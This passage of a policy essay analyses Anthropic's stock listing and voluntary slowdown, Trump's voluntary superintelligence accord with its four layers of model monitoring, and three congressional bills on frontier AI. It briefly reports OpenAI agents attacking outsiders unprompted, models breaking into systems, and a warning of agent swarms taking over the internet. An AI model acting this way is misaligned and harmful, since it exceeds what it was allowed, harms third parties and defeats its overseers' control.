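Karpf thinks the listing shows Amodei's priorities, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and it was dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attacks, so the delay may have had more than one cause.

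Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. American companies have to tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for leaving them out, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning included whatever the executives thought.

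In June, Anthropic's in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute, said that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "full speed ahead". *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued, by contrast, that the company had understated the danger.

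By the end of November Anthropic had begun to slow down without an agreement. Parekh lists the steps:

- a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help make later ones more capable
- a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting to train the next model
- the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved
- a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company is better at detecting misuse.

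These steps weaken Giansiracusa's criticism, especially the six weeks, which are a long time when competitors are only months behind. But their value as evidence is limited. Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, and the 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants in law. Anthropic had also put Claude Fable 5.2 on sale earlier that month, so it had a new product to sell during the pause in releases. Amodei announced the steps 11 days after the company had sold its shares. OpenAI also slowed down somewhat, disclosing at about the same time that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

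The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the plan to do Anthropic much harm. They may have thought the rules would protect it, or that a company able to pause must be well ahead, which would support the advertising claim. Or they may have doubted that Congress would pass anything. Other news about AI also moved the shares that week, so the price is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and it is even weaker evidence of why Amodei wrote the essay.

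Amodei probably did not invent the danger to promote Anthropic's stock market listing, since Scott Alexander has traced his worries about AI back to 2013. In June Amodei wrote that people fear AI because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and that better marketing was not the answer. However, the listing gave Anthropic public shareholders, who may resist the next delay.

### Trump's accord with the companies

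President Trump first responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, by calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September, he met the industry's leaders to sign a document about those risks.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies that train frontier models should set up four layers of control: monitoring of the models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.

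The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Karpf had warned against this arrangement, but now the president was the one asking for it. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Two months later, Sacks described a binding version of similar controls as regulatory capture. His position is consistent if he objects to regulation in general, but it is hard to see why companies should be trusted to police themselves if they cannot be trusted to help write a law.

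On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The people who first warned about superintelligence meant a machine that humans might be unable to control, but Trump used the word for an American achievement. Basu observes that Trump increasingly saw dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, which suggests that the White House saw the danger mainly as a security matter. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes Trump in early November, around the time of the midterms, as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United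 States far behind China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI had "bad elements" to manage, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

His language had softened more than his policy. Throughout the autumn he accepted voluntary controls but resisted binding ones. The companies' warnings may have helped shift his language from "hoax" to "guardrails", but so may the hacking incidents and an election in which many voters were hostile to AI. Amodei was unlikely to persuade him, given how the administration had treated Anthropic since February.

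### What the bills would do

By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Amodei had asked for all of this except putting the regulator in Commerce, so Carney could fairly say that big business helped shape the general design, although some details are less convenient for the companies.

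| | Amodei's November plan | The bills |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Binding | The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal standards |
| Release of a model | The government may block it after testing | The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders with employee-like access | The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, uses government evaluators |
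| Speed of progress | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds | The SAFE AI Act lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Liability | Obeying the rules does not protect a company from lawsuits | The SAFE AI Act makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Amodei's plan would let a company release a model unless the government found an unacceptable risk. Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the company wait for permission, so a slow regulator would delay every advanced model, including safe ones. Large companies could withstand the delay better than small ones, so although the bill is stricter than what Anthropic requested, it could also protect the company more from smaller competitors.

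The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from what the companies wanted. Its use of government evaluators would answer Karpf's objection about who pays the salaries. Its liability rule would apply to incidents like the one at OpenAI, where agents attacked outsiders without being told to, and victims would not have to rely on the company's promises. Anthropic's 2024 liability proposal covered only catastrophes, whereas this rule would also cover smaller harms. OpenAI's essay of 30 November contained nothing comparable.

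The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, and Trump signed it, the main duties would not apply until the summer of 2028. In September, Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.
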